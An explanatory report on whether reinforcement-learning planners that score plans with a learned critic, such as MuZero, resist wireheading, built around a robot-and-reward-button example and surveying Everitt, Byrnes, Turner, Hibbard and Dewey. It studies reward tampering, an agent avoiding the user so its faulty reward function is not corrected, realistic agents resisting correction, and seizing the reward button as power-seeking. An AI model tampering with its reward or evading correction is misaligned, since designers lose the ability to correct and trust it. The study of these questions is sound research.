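# Whether agents that evaluate plans with a learned value function resist wireheading

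## Learned value functions, planning and wireheading

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the training process delivers at each step, and the designers try to make it high when the agent does what they want. In wireheading, or reward tampering, the agent raises this number by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot has wireheaded if it finds a way to write high scores into its own reward memory and then stops cleaning.

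Some agents plan by imagining several courses of action, estimating how well each would turn out, and taking the best. Much of the estimate comes from a value function learned from past reward. Researchers disagree about whether such agents resist wireheading. Some argue that an agent that has earned reward only by cleaning will score cleaning plans high and tampering plans low, and so will not tamper with its reward. Others reply that training pushes the value function to predict reward from any source, including tampering.

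### Reward, return and the value function

The reward signal is whatever number reaches the agent at a given step, regardless of what caused it. An agent that cared only about the next number would be short-sighted, so the usual objective adds up future rewards and gives later ones less weight. Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Expectation Models for Control*, state the standard version, in which the agent chooses actions to maximise the expected discounted return:

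G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. A reward of r on every step forever has a finite return, r / (1 − γ).

The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its current policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Computing this exactly is usually impossible, so the agent learns an estimate, called a critic, typically with a neural network. Some critics take only a state as input, while others, usually written Q, take a state and an action. The network also estimates values for states the agent has never visited by generalising from its training states, but these estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate.

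A reward model, unlike the critic, learns to predict the reward on a single step. Steve Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains why a planner benefits from having both. Suppose the critic's estimate drops suddenly halfway through an imagined sequence. The drop could mean that the agent has just collected a reward, which no longer lies in the future, or that the critic is inconsistent. A separate reward prediction for that step distinguishes the two cases.

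The most common way to train a critic is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*. The agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. The algorithm then computes the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last term is what the critic predicted before the move. The first two are a better-informed estimate of the same quantity, because they include one reward that has really arrived. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

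V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The step size α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves for a given TD error. Sutton and Barto illustrate TD learning with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. Five minutes later the commuter reaches the car, sees rain, and now expects another 35 minutes. If elapsed minutes count as the reward and there is no discounting, the TD error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes. With α = 0.5, the estimate for leaving the office rises from 30 to 35 minutes immediately, before the commuter knows when the journey will end.

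The new estimate depends on another estimate, V(s′), which may also be wrong. Only the reward, r, adds new information from outside. When the critic is accurate for the current policy, the errors average to zero and the estimates stop drifting.

### The critic's two jobs

Many systems use the critic only to train the policy, not to choose actions. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, a policy network picks each action. The training algorithm then compares the outcome with the critic's prediction and makes the action more likely in similar situations if the outcome was better than predicted, or less likely if it was worse. Deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behaviour. Some methods for training language models don't use a critic at all.

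Planners do use the critic when choosing an action. The best-known examples are AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi, and its successor MuZero. AlphaZero looks ahead with a simulator that contains the rules of the game. MuZero instead learns a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

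MuZero plans with three networks. The first turns the recent observations into an internal state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The second takes an internal state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and returns the critic's estimate of its value, together with a probability for each possible next action. Each simulation in the search follows a path of imagined actions until it reaches a state that the search has not yet examined, uses the critic to estimate that state's value, and passes the resulting score back to the actions along the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then samples a real action in proportion to how often the search tried each one.

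The score that a simulation passes back to its starting point is

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where r₁ to rₙ are now the predicted rewards on the n imagined steps and sₙ is the state in which the imagined sequence stops. The planner adds up the rewards it expects within its horizon and lets the critic stand in for everything after that. A longer horizon shifts weight from the critic to the reward model. In board games, where the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the intermediate terms vanish and the critic's estimate is the whole score.

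Robotics researchers use the same formula. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduced TD-MPC, a planner that samples candidate sequences of movements, runs each through a learned world model for a fixed number of steps, and adds a discounted critic estimate at the end. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) keeps this structure, so the design is still in use, well beyond board games.

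As *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains, older forms of tree search valued the last state of a path by playing random moves onward from it, whereas MuZero uses a learned value function, or critic. This matters for wireheading because random play inside a faithful simulator would at least sometimes reach the reward that tampering yields, while a critic's estimates can reflect only its training. MuZero relies on its network's prediction even at the end of a game, where AlphaZero's search uses the true result from the simulator. Byrnes makes the general condition explicit for the agents he has in mind, which cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical situations and learn about it only from the rewards they receive.

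In MuZero, every term in a plan's score is a prediction. If pressing some button would produce an enormous reward, that reward doesn't affect the plan's score until the reward model or the critic predicts it.

The agent's choices can also depend on a policy network, though. MuZero's search spends more of its simulations on actions that the policy network already favours. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the policy network alone. A planning agent might therefore not tamper with its reward because its search barely explored the tampering plan, and an observer could easily mistake this for a low score from the critic.

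The same critic can influence both an agent's current choice of action and the policy it learns. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes how MuZero's search, which uses the critic's estimates, both selects actions and generates the targets from which the policy network learns. Some designs use separate copies of the critic for planning and training. In the baseline planner that *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes, one set of critics scores the ends of imagined plans, and another supplies the V(s′) term for training.

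The dispute about wireheading concerns how agents score plans. A PPO critic never compares a tampering plan with a cleaning plan, since it only evaluates what the agent has already done. In a note to *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay often cited in this debate, Turner says that it addresses PPO-like methods. He adds that he has considered a few planning set-ups and thinks the key lessons carry over. That may be right, but it needs its own argument, because a planner explicitly compares futures, which a PPO policy need not do.

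### What counts as wireheading

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the most careful account of how tampering can happen. They start from the fact that reward is produced by a physical process, in which sensors gather information, a program (the reward function) turns it into a number, and the number is sent to the agent. An agent that acts in the same world may be able to tamper with any part of this process.

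An agent could change the reward function itself. Everitt and colleagues build a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two floor tiles hold the reward per rock and the reward per diamond, and stepping on a tile flips its sign. The designers want only diamonds, but the agent that collects the most reward sets both tiles to +1 and then brings in as many rocks and diamonds as it can. Where people train or update the reward function, an agent can get a similar result by influencing the updates. In the same grid world, visiting the user corrects the reward function, so an agent that gets more reward because of an error has a reason to avoid the user.

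An agent could also leave the function intact and overwrite its output, the stored number that the training process reads. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A sufficiently capable agent could use it to set the score directly.

The agent could also cause the sensors to send false information to a reward function that works correctly. A self-driving car might find a GPS fault that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In a second grid world, the agent can do the equivalent of taping pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. Interfering with the sensors deprives the agent of information it may need, but only if it shares those sensors with the reward function.

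Some writers use "wireheading" only for interference with the reward function and its output. The wider sense is more useful because the question about value functions arises for all three routes.

Everitt and colleagues leave out what they call gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly written reward function without altering the machinery that implements it. A cleaning robot games its reward if it tips out the bin and puts the same trash away again. The mathematics of states, actions and rewards does not mark any part of the world as "the reward function", so whether an act is gaming or tampering depends on what the designers intended and which conditions they were counting on.

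Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. Byrnes looks instead at what the agent wants. An agent with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while one with a strong drive cares only about reward. An agent with only a weak drive may therefore turn down a chance to tamper if tampering would mean giving up enough of something else it wants.

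### A robot, some trash and a button

A small example, adapted from Turner's essay, illustrates the disagreement. In Turner's version, a person presses a button to reinforce an agent for putting trash in a can. Similarly, in Byrnes's *Reward button alignment*, the designers deliberately connect the reward function to a button on a wall, and a person presses it. In this report's version, the button is a design flaw, and the robot can press it without help.

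The robot earns a reward of 1 on every step in which it puts away a piece of trash, and the trash never runs out. The designers forgot to disconnect a button that is two steps' walk away. Each press takes one step and writes a reward of 10 into the memory that the training process reads, and the button never wears out. Walking earns no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

Endless cleaning is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Once the critic has learned this value, further cleaning doesn't change its estimate, because the TD error for another step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Endless pressing is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, counted from the first press. Reaching the button from the trash takes two steps without reward, so pressing is worth 0.81 × 100 = 81 from there. If the only aim is to collect reward, the robot should go to the button.

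Now let the robot plan two steps ahead. Staying with the trash scores 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 10, which equals the true return, as it should when the critic is accurate. Walking to the button scores

0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × V(beside the button)

and everything depends on the last term. Planning three steps ahead brings the first press inside the horizon, and the score becomes 0.81 times the predicted reward for a press plus 0.729 times the critic's estimate of what follows. With the true figures, 10 and 100, this again gives 81.

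The robot can only estimate the true figures, using its reward model and its critic. The reward model, which has never trained on a press, might predict a reward of 0 for pressing even if the world model correctly predicts that a press will write 10 into the reward memory. If the critic's estimate for the spot beside the button is also low, the robot continues with the trash instead of pressing the button.

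## The argument that an agent's current values reject tampering

Some researchers expect planning agents in general to behave like this robot and carry on with their task even when tampering would bring far more reward. Their reasoning, the argument from current values, has four premises:

1. The agent carries out the plan that its present critic scores highest.
2. That critic learned from experience in which the agent earned reward by doing the task and never by tampering.
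3. The critic therefore scores tampering below the task.
4. If a plan would change the critic, the agent still uses its present critic to score everything that would happen after the change.

So the agent does not tamper with its reward. Premise 4 is needed because an agent might foresee that pressing the button a few times would train its critic to rate pressing very highly. If it counted those later ratings in the plan's favour, it would have a reason to start pressing, even if its current critic gave the plan a low score.

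The usual sources for the argument are Steve Byrnes and Alex Turner, though neither sets it out as a list or claims that wireheading is impossible. "Critic" here is shorthand for whatever scores the plans. In a planner like MuZero, the score combines the value network's estimates with the reward model's predictions, and the argument requires both networks to have learned from the task alone.

### The robot's scores

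Suppose the robot's reward model has learned to predict 1 for each piece of trash put away and 0 for everything else, including a press of the button. Suppose also that its critic gives 10 for standing by the trash and 0 for standing beside the button. A plan to clean for three steps scores

1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 10 = 2.71 + 7.29 = 10

A plan to walk to the button and press it once scores

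0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 0 = 0

The robot chooses cleaning, which is worth 10, over a course of action worth 81, because neither network has ever trained on a press.

An estimate of 0 beside the button is too low, which favors the argument. The critic is supposed to estimate the return under the robot's current policy, and under that policy the robot would walk back from the button and resume cleaning, which is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The table shows how the score changes with this estimate and with better predictions about the press.

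| Plan | Predicted reward for the press | Critic's estimate after the third step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean for three steps | no press | 10 | 10 |
| Walk to the button and press | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the button and press | 0 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Walk to the button and press | 10 | 8.1 | 14 |
| Walk to the button and press | 10 | 100 | 81 |

Cleaning still wins at 5.9, though by a smaller margin. But if the reward model correctly predicts a reward of 10 for pressing the button, the button plan scores 14 and the robot presses it, even though its critic has learned nothing about pressing. When the critic's estimate is 8.1, the robot presses the button if the predicted reward is above about 5.1.

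### Byrnes on planners and their desires

Byrnes made the general case in 2021, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He describes a model-based agent as a planner with desires (the critic and the reward model) and a demon (the learning rule) that edits them. The demon compares the reward received with how desirable the planner found the situation, then edits the desires to shrink the difference. Byrnes calls the demon a simpleton because it doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean. It follows rules of thumb, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time.

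The planner and demon together form a reward-maximising system, but the planner alone pursues the desires that the demon has given it so far. Byrnes concludes that such a planner is generally trying to do something other than maximise the reward signal. He still thinks it is a bad idea to control a robot with a remote that has a reward button, but he doubts that the robot would necessarily want to grab the remote.

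He is blunter in his series of posts on brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that learns and thinks on similar principles to the human brain. A major theme of the series, according to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, is that the brain uses its own form of model-based reinforcement learning. In the ninth post, he states flatly that such systems do not judge plans by their expected future rewards. One part of the system proposes a plan, a set of learned predictors estimates its consequences, and a simple built-in part accepts or rejects the plan based largely on those estimates. The predictors act as the critic, and their estimates may differ from the reward that would actually follow.

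Byrnes adds that an agent can know that a plan would bring an enormous reward and still give it a mediocre score, because the score comes from the predictors, and knowledge in the world model does not automatically correct them. His example is cocaine, which he has read about but never tried. Similarly, the robot's world model could learn about the button from a manual for its hardware, but its reward model and critic learn from rewards the robot has received.

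This explains how an agent could understand tampering and not be inclined to do it. But the explanation holds only while the critic's estimates differ from the true returns, and Byrnes himself thinks that a critic that matched future reward perfectly would lead to wireheading.

### Turner on what reward does

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner explains how reward changes a learner, using the example of someone who goes for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the process that determines which thoughts and actions a reward strengthens, then makes the thoughts that led to the bite more likely to recur, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see friends. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater",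 because "reward" makes it sound as though the agent must want it.

Turner then imagines an agent that has learned to put trash away and comes to understand the button that delivers its reward. It can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce pressing the button. He asks why it would press it, when nothing in its training has strengthened decisions made for the sake of an update. Later in the essay, he makes the stronger claim that an intelligent agent would leave the button alone because it would foresee that if it came to care about these updates, it would stop putting trash away.

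Textbook theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy that collects the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate for every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a very rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, enough repetitions will raise the estimates along the route, and the agent will set off to get it. Turner replies that the conditions of these theorems don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so a sensible agent doesn't explore that way and may never try tampering.

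That reply refutes the claim that the theorems guarantee tampering. It is much weaker evidence that tampering is unlikely, because an agent can find one button without trying everything.

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which have no world model for imagining plans. The essay therefore no longer covers the agents that the four premises describe.

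In a later footnote, he says that AIXI would probably optimise reward. AIXI is an idealised agent that plans to collect as much reward as possible, and no computer could run it. He does not expect the same of Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero and MuZero use, when a neural network evaluates the ends of the imagined paths. He suggests that the key factor is probably how much of the agent's computation comes from search at run time.

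Turner expects this but does not argue for it, and the accuracy of the reward predictions seems to matter more than how far ahead the agent searches. A deeper search does give predicted rewards more weight. But if the reward model predicts 0 for every button press, the robot can search a hundred steps ahead without finding any reward at the button. Three steps are enough if the reward model is correct. AIXI plans with the best reward predictions its evidence allows, and it has no separately trained critic whose estimates could lag behind them.

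### What the design settles

The programmers decide how an agent chooses among plans and which critic it uses, so anyone can check premises 1 and 4 by reading the code.

For a planner that takes the highest-scoring plan, premise 1 is true almost by definition. The main exception is exploration. An agent like MuZero samples its actions and will occasionally do something that scored badly, so it may still press the button on rare occasions even if its values reject doing so. Designers could also build a planning agent specifically to maximise future reward, as a commenter under Byrnes's 2021 essay points out. The commenter agrees with Byrnes about reinforcement learning agents, but says that most analyses of this kind simply assume a reward-maximising planner.

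As for premise 4, a planner of this kind uses one critic for the whole search. It may simulate a sequence in which the robot presses the button and the learning rule then changes the critic, but it evaluates the end of that sequence with the critic's current weights. To use the changed critic instead, the planner would need extra code to predict the new weights and load them partway through the simulation.

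This guarantees less than Turner's stronger claim requires. The present critic scores the future after the change, but nothing in the code makes that score low. The robot's critic takes the state of the room as its input, and the critic's own weights are not part of the room. After an imagined press it returns 8.1, the value of the room if the robot goes back to cleaning, although the updated robot might well press again. The plan scores lower than cleaning only because the robot spends time away from the trash. The score doesn't account for the possibility that the robot will stop cleaning after the update.

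To reject the button for Turner's reason, the robot would need a world model that predicts the robot's behavior after the update and a critic that gives a low value to a future in which the trash stays on the floor. The estimate would then fall from 8.1 to 0. People can reason this way. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard says he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him. MuZero has no comparable model of itself, and its networks don't predict changes to their own weights.

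### What depends on training

Premise 2, that the agent has never received reward for tampering, depends on the agent's history. Turner makes this partly the designers' responsibility. If an agent might hit the button while exploring early in training, he says, they should keep the button away until the agent can model the effects of pressing it. This is sensible advice for a button on a wall, but it is harder to follow when nobody has listed all the ways to raise the reward. If the robot bumps into the forgotten button while chasing trash, premise 2 is false.

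Byrnes gives some support to the idea that a critic's preferences come from its training rewards. He notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that if a programmer sets MuZero's reward function to always return 0, the algorithm will produce random outputs forever. An agent that starts from random weights can get its preferences only from reward. This does not establish which preferences a particular history of rewards will produce.

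The low score for tampering (premise 3) therefore doesn't follow from a history without tampering. Training determines the critic's estimates only for situations like those in its data, and several rules can fit the same data. The robot's critic may have learned that value comes from putting trash away or from high numbers in the reward memory. As long as the robot only cleans, a 1 appears in the memory exactly when a piece of trash goes in the can, so both rules predict the same returns and give TD errors of zero. But a critic that tracks trash gives pressing the button no value, while one that tracks the memory gives it a very high value.

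Turner uses the same ambiguity against the argument that training should produce agents that aim at reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. He says training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. He also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it. This seems right, but the same reasoning implies that selection can't favour the trash over the reward memory either.

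So Turner needs a further reason to think the agent will come to value putting trash away rather than reward. He argues that while the agent puts trash away, its network is probably processing things like trash and cans, and reward strengthens those computations. He answers the question of why an early agent wouldn't think about reward instead by asking why it wouldn't think about the blue walls of the room it's in.

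The blue walls are not a very good comparison. An agent that trains in many rooms will get reward in rooms with other colours, and its critic will learn to ignore the walls. It will never get reward without a change in its reward memory. Turner comes close to granting this when he discusses agents that train on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Every task could strengthen thoughts about reward, while the skills for any one task get reinforcement only in a narrow context. He adds that such training also selects equally hard for doing the rewarded activities, and that a desire for reward is only one of the values that could produce them. (In 2025 he conceded that language models may well have thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning.)

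Byrnes points out that an agent can only desire things for which its world model has a concept. If nothing in the robot's world model corresponds to its reward memory, its critic cannot attach value to the memory itself, and a low score for the button is a reasonable guess. That guess becomes less safe as the agent learns how its training works, because its critic could then come to favour the button. Yet Turner's stronger claim requires the same knowledge, since the agent must foresee what pressing the button would do to its values to have a reason to refuse.

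### A claimed solution and a reply

Two commenters argue about this under *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short forum post that separates gaming from the three routes to tampering much as Everitt and colleagues do. One commenter would group all the forms of tampering together because, in their view, model-based AI solves them. Suppose a cleaning robot evaluates its plans with its current value model, which is about trash. It would reject any plan to interfere with its cameras, value function or internal signals, because each would lead to less cleaning.

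The other commenter replies that reinforcement learning agents already use their current value function to evaluate what to do, and can't recall an algorithm in which the agent estimates how its actions would change its own code and then judges them with the new code. (The answer was "AIXI?", presumably because AIXI adds up the rewards it expects to receive, including any from a reward function it has altered.) If existing agents already work this way, using the current value function can't be what protects an agent. The commenter argues that the outcome depends on the content of that function, and that nothing necessarily prevents it from assigning a high value to tampering.

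The commenter replies that tampering with the reward could be a very good way to preserve the current value function, in which case an agent might do it without caring about reward. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes in a footnote, similarly expects that an AI would want control of the button to prevent updates it didn't endorse, and he calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. The commenter's other example is a value function that starts from the weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It would probably give a high score to a plan of typing a command that will make you feel amazingly good, and the agent might be tempted to follow that plan.

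The cleaning example does not answer this, because it assumes the disputed point, that the value model is about trash. The commenter who replied allows that wireheading could be unlikely in practice and objects only to calling the problem solved.

The commenter who had claimed a solution then restated it, saying that the robust way to avoid wireheading is to make value a function of the variables in the agent's world model. A traditional reinforcement learner's value function instead approximates the sum of future rewards. The commenter thereby conceded a good deal, since a critic learns to approximate that sum.

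## How the argument relates to current-utility and model-based-utility agents

The commenter's restated proposal, to make value a function of the variables in the agent's world model, comes from an older literature about idealised agents. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility. Several papers prove that some of these agents would not change their own goals. The theorems resemble the argument from current values, but most of them assume the agent already has a utility function, whereas a critic is still learning from reward.

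Much of this work responds to a thought experiment that Ring and Orseau published in 2011. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes the experiment and tries to answer it. Ring and Orseau give an agent a delusion box, which can replace the agent's observations, including its reward, with anything the agent chooses. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the box can supply a reward of 1 on every step. Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability p, and would average a reward of r without it. Using the box is then worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). If r is 0.8, using the box is worth more once p passes about 83%, and the agent can push p towards 1 by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

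Ring and Orseau make a related argument about an agent with no reward signal, whose utility is 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal. That agent's utility function never changes, so a fixed utility function is not enough to prevent tampering if the agent can satisfy it by falsifying its observations.

### Three ways to score the button

An agent can score an imagined future by adding up the reward it would actually receive:

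r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

It can instead take the reward function it has today, R₀, and apply it to every future state, whatever function is running by then:

R₀(s₁) + γR₀(s₂) + γ²R₀(s₃) + …

Or it can apply a utility function u to the state of the world that its model infers at each step, written here as b for belief:

u(b₁) + γu(b₂) + γ²u(b₃) + …

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe the move from received reward to the current reward function as a change to the utility function. The agent still sums rewards over future steps, but it calculates each one with today's reward function instead of the version in force at that step. An agent that scores plans this way is a current-utility agent. A model-based utility function also changes the function's input.

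To see why the input matters, suppose the robot's reward function counts trash through the robot's camera. A screen two steps away, next to the button, plays a video in which ten pieces of trash go into a can on every step. The table gives the scores for a robot that knows exactly what each plan would do.

| Plan | Received reward | Current reward function | Model-based utility |
|---|---|---|---|
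| Keep cleaning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Walk to the button and keep pressing it | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the screen and keep watching it | 81 | 81 | 0 |

Pressing the button changes the number in the reward memory but puts no trash away, so the current reward function assigns it no reward. That function wrongly rewards the video, because its only input is the camera image. A utility function over inferred states assigns the video 0 as long as the robot's model represents it as a video.

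The button scores 0 only because the reward function R₀ is defined here as the program that counts trash. If a designer instead defined R₀ as "whatever number is in the reward memory", the button would score 81 again, even though the function would never change.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the difference between reward and utility with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a life of pleasant delusions. An agent that maximises received reward would enter the machine, while one that maximises the utility of the real state of the world would stay out.

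### Proofs about agents that can rewrite themselves

Current-utility scoring goes back at least to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. Schmidhuber addressed this by having the agent evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this remedy succeeds. In its model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have on the next step. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. The paper compares three agents.

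The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to adopt a function that returns 1 in every situation, which gives a total of 1 / (1 − γ), the highest possible. For example, a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface could use the bug to install such a function. It would then have no reason to play well, and might care only about stopping anyone from restoring the old function.

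The ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts that future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions. Self-modification therefore has no effect on the score, so the agent neither seeks nor avoids it and may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how its modified self would behave. If its initial policy is optimal by this standard, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by its original utility function. So the chess program would refuse to install the utility function that always returns 1, because it predicts that its future self would then stop trying to win.

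A variant of the robot example shows how the last two agents differ. Suppose the robot can flip a switch while it cleans, without losing any time, and doing so would end its interest in trash from the next step on. The ignorant robot scores cleaning at 10 whether or not it flips the switch. The realistic robot scores flipping the switch at 1, because it would put away only one piece of trash before it changed, so it doesn't flip the switch.

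A planner like MuZero is closest to the ignorant agent, since it doesn't predict changes to its own weights. Turner's stronger claim is that an intelligent agent would leave the button alone because it foresees how pressing it would change the agent. That claim requires a realistic agent, which predicts such changes.

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility functions depend on which modifications it has made, and that the agent knows what each modification would do. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches by following its policies. It is still stronger than an earlier result by Hibbard, who showed that one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, assuming that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain and that nothing in its environment can read or write its program. Everitt and colleagues show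 that every optimal policy makes at most harmless changes.

They also point out in a footnote that their result doesn't rule out the chess program altering the software that reports the game's score. The program would keep its utility function but feed it false information, much like the robot in front of the screen. The result also has a drawback, because a realistic agent with a badly chosen utility function will resist correction, and one that is supposed to learn its utility function over time has a reason to modify itself to stop learning.

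### When the reward function changes from outside

The paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues extends this analysis to reward functions that people update. In its grid world of rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks, and visiting the user would correct it. A current-utility agent that takes account of changes in its future behaviour avoids the user, leaves the two reward tiles alone, and gathers rocks. One that ignores these changes doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

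The agent's ignorance is an advantage here because it gives the agent no reason to protect a faulty reward function. The better agent depends on whether the designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it.

Both results require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people can inspect it, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also require the reward for a future state to depend only on that state, not on which reward function is installed by then. The result for the agent that foresees its own changes also requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn from the user's reaction.

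Even when these conditions hold, the conclusion is only that the agent has no instrumental goal of changing its reward function, meaning that changing it would not help the agent get reward. The agent could still change the function as a side effect of something else.

These results concern agents that can evaluate their reward function on any imagined state. For agents with learned values, Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses to suggest that some variants of SARSA, which trains its estimates on the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally take account of changes in the agent's future behaviour. Q-learning, which trains on the action the agent currently rates best, may naturally ignore them. This difference concerns how the agent predicts its own behaviour, and both algorithms still learn from the reward the agent receives.

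### Utility over an inferred world

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box starts from his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness, and he evaluates it from his mental model, not from what he can see at that moment. So he proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then computes

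u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

where h is the history, q is the inferred model, and z is a possible sequence of hidden states in that model. The agent doesn't know which sequence is the true one, so it averages their utilities, weighted by probability.

Hibbard tests the idea in a very small environment with three true-or-false variables. They follow a fixed cycle, except that one of them has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. The agent can see two of the variables and gets utility for matching the third, which it has to infer. It can also overwrite its own observations, which gives it a simple delusion box. Hibbard proves that once the agent has learned the right model, it will not use the box, because its guesses about the hidden variable would get worse as random changes accumulated. A guess with no information earns an average utility of only 0.5.

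In a second example, the agent must predict a variable it can observe directly. With its senses intact, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps deluding itself, the average falls to 0.5.

Both agents avoid the box because they need the information. Hibbard acknowledges that in a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no further value on observing. It would also have no reason to choose the box, since false observations don't improve the state it infers. The robot's case is more like this one, because pressing the button needn't deprive the robot of any information but doesn't put any trash away either.

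Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates the approach with examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. The approach also requires the designers to specify the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for a match in the learned model. The matching may fail, and even when it succeeds, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, a utility function computed from the model only approximates what the designers intended, because the agent builds the model from limited experience and computing power.

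Neural networks make the matching harder. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1) means 90% confidence in one state of the world. After the predictive model changes, the same pair might mean 10% confidence. A utility function based on the old meaning would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed. They conclude that utility over beliefs can solve the problem of falsified inputs, but only if the function interprets the beliefs correctly and the beliefs contain the facts relevant to the task.

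If the robot planned with MuZero, a model-based utility function would have to identify trash from MuZero's internal states. MuZero trains those states only to help predict rewards, values and moves, so they needn't distinguish trash in the can from a 1 in the reward memory.

### Agents that learn what to value

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) tries to avoid writing down a complete utility function. His agent has a set of candidate functions and revises their probabilities as it gains experience. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the design with a drone delivering a sandwich to either someone's home or their workplace. The drone starts with two utility functions, one for each destination, and gives them equal weight. If it judged everything by this current mixture, it would see no benefit in giving up a little utility to find out where the customer is, because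 both destinations would look equally good.

So Dewey has the agent score each possible history by the utility functions that the history would make probable:

score of an action = Σ P(h | action) Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and U is a candidate utility function. Like the hedonistic agent, this agent judges the future by the goals it will have then, but its designers fix P(U | h), the rule for learning from a history, in advance. The agent therefore gains nothing by damaging the hardware that stores its goals, unless the rule treats that history as evidence for a utility function that is easier to satisfy. The inner sum is a function of h, so the agent has a single fixed utility function over histories.

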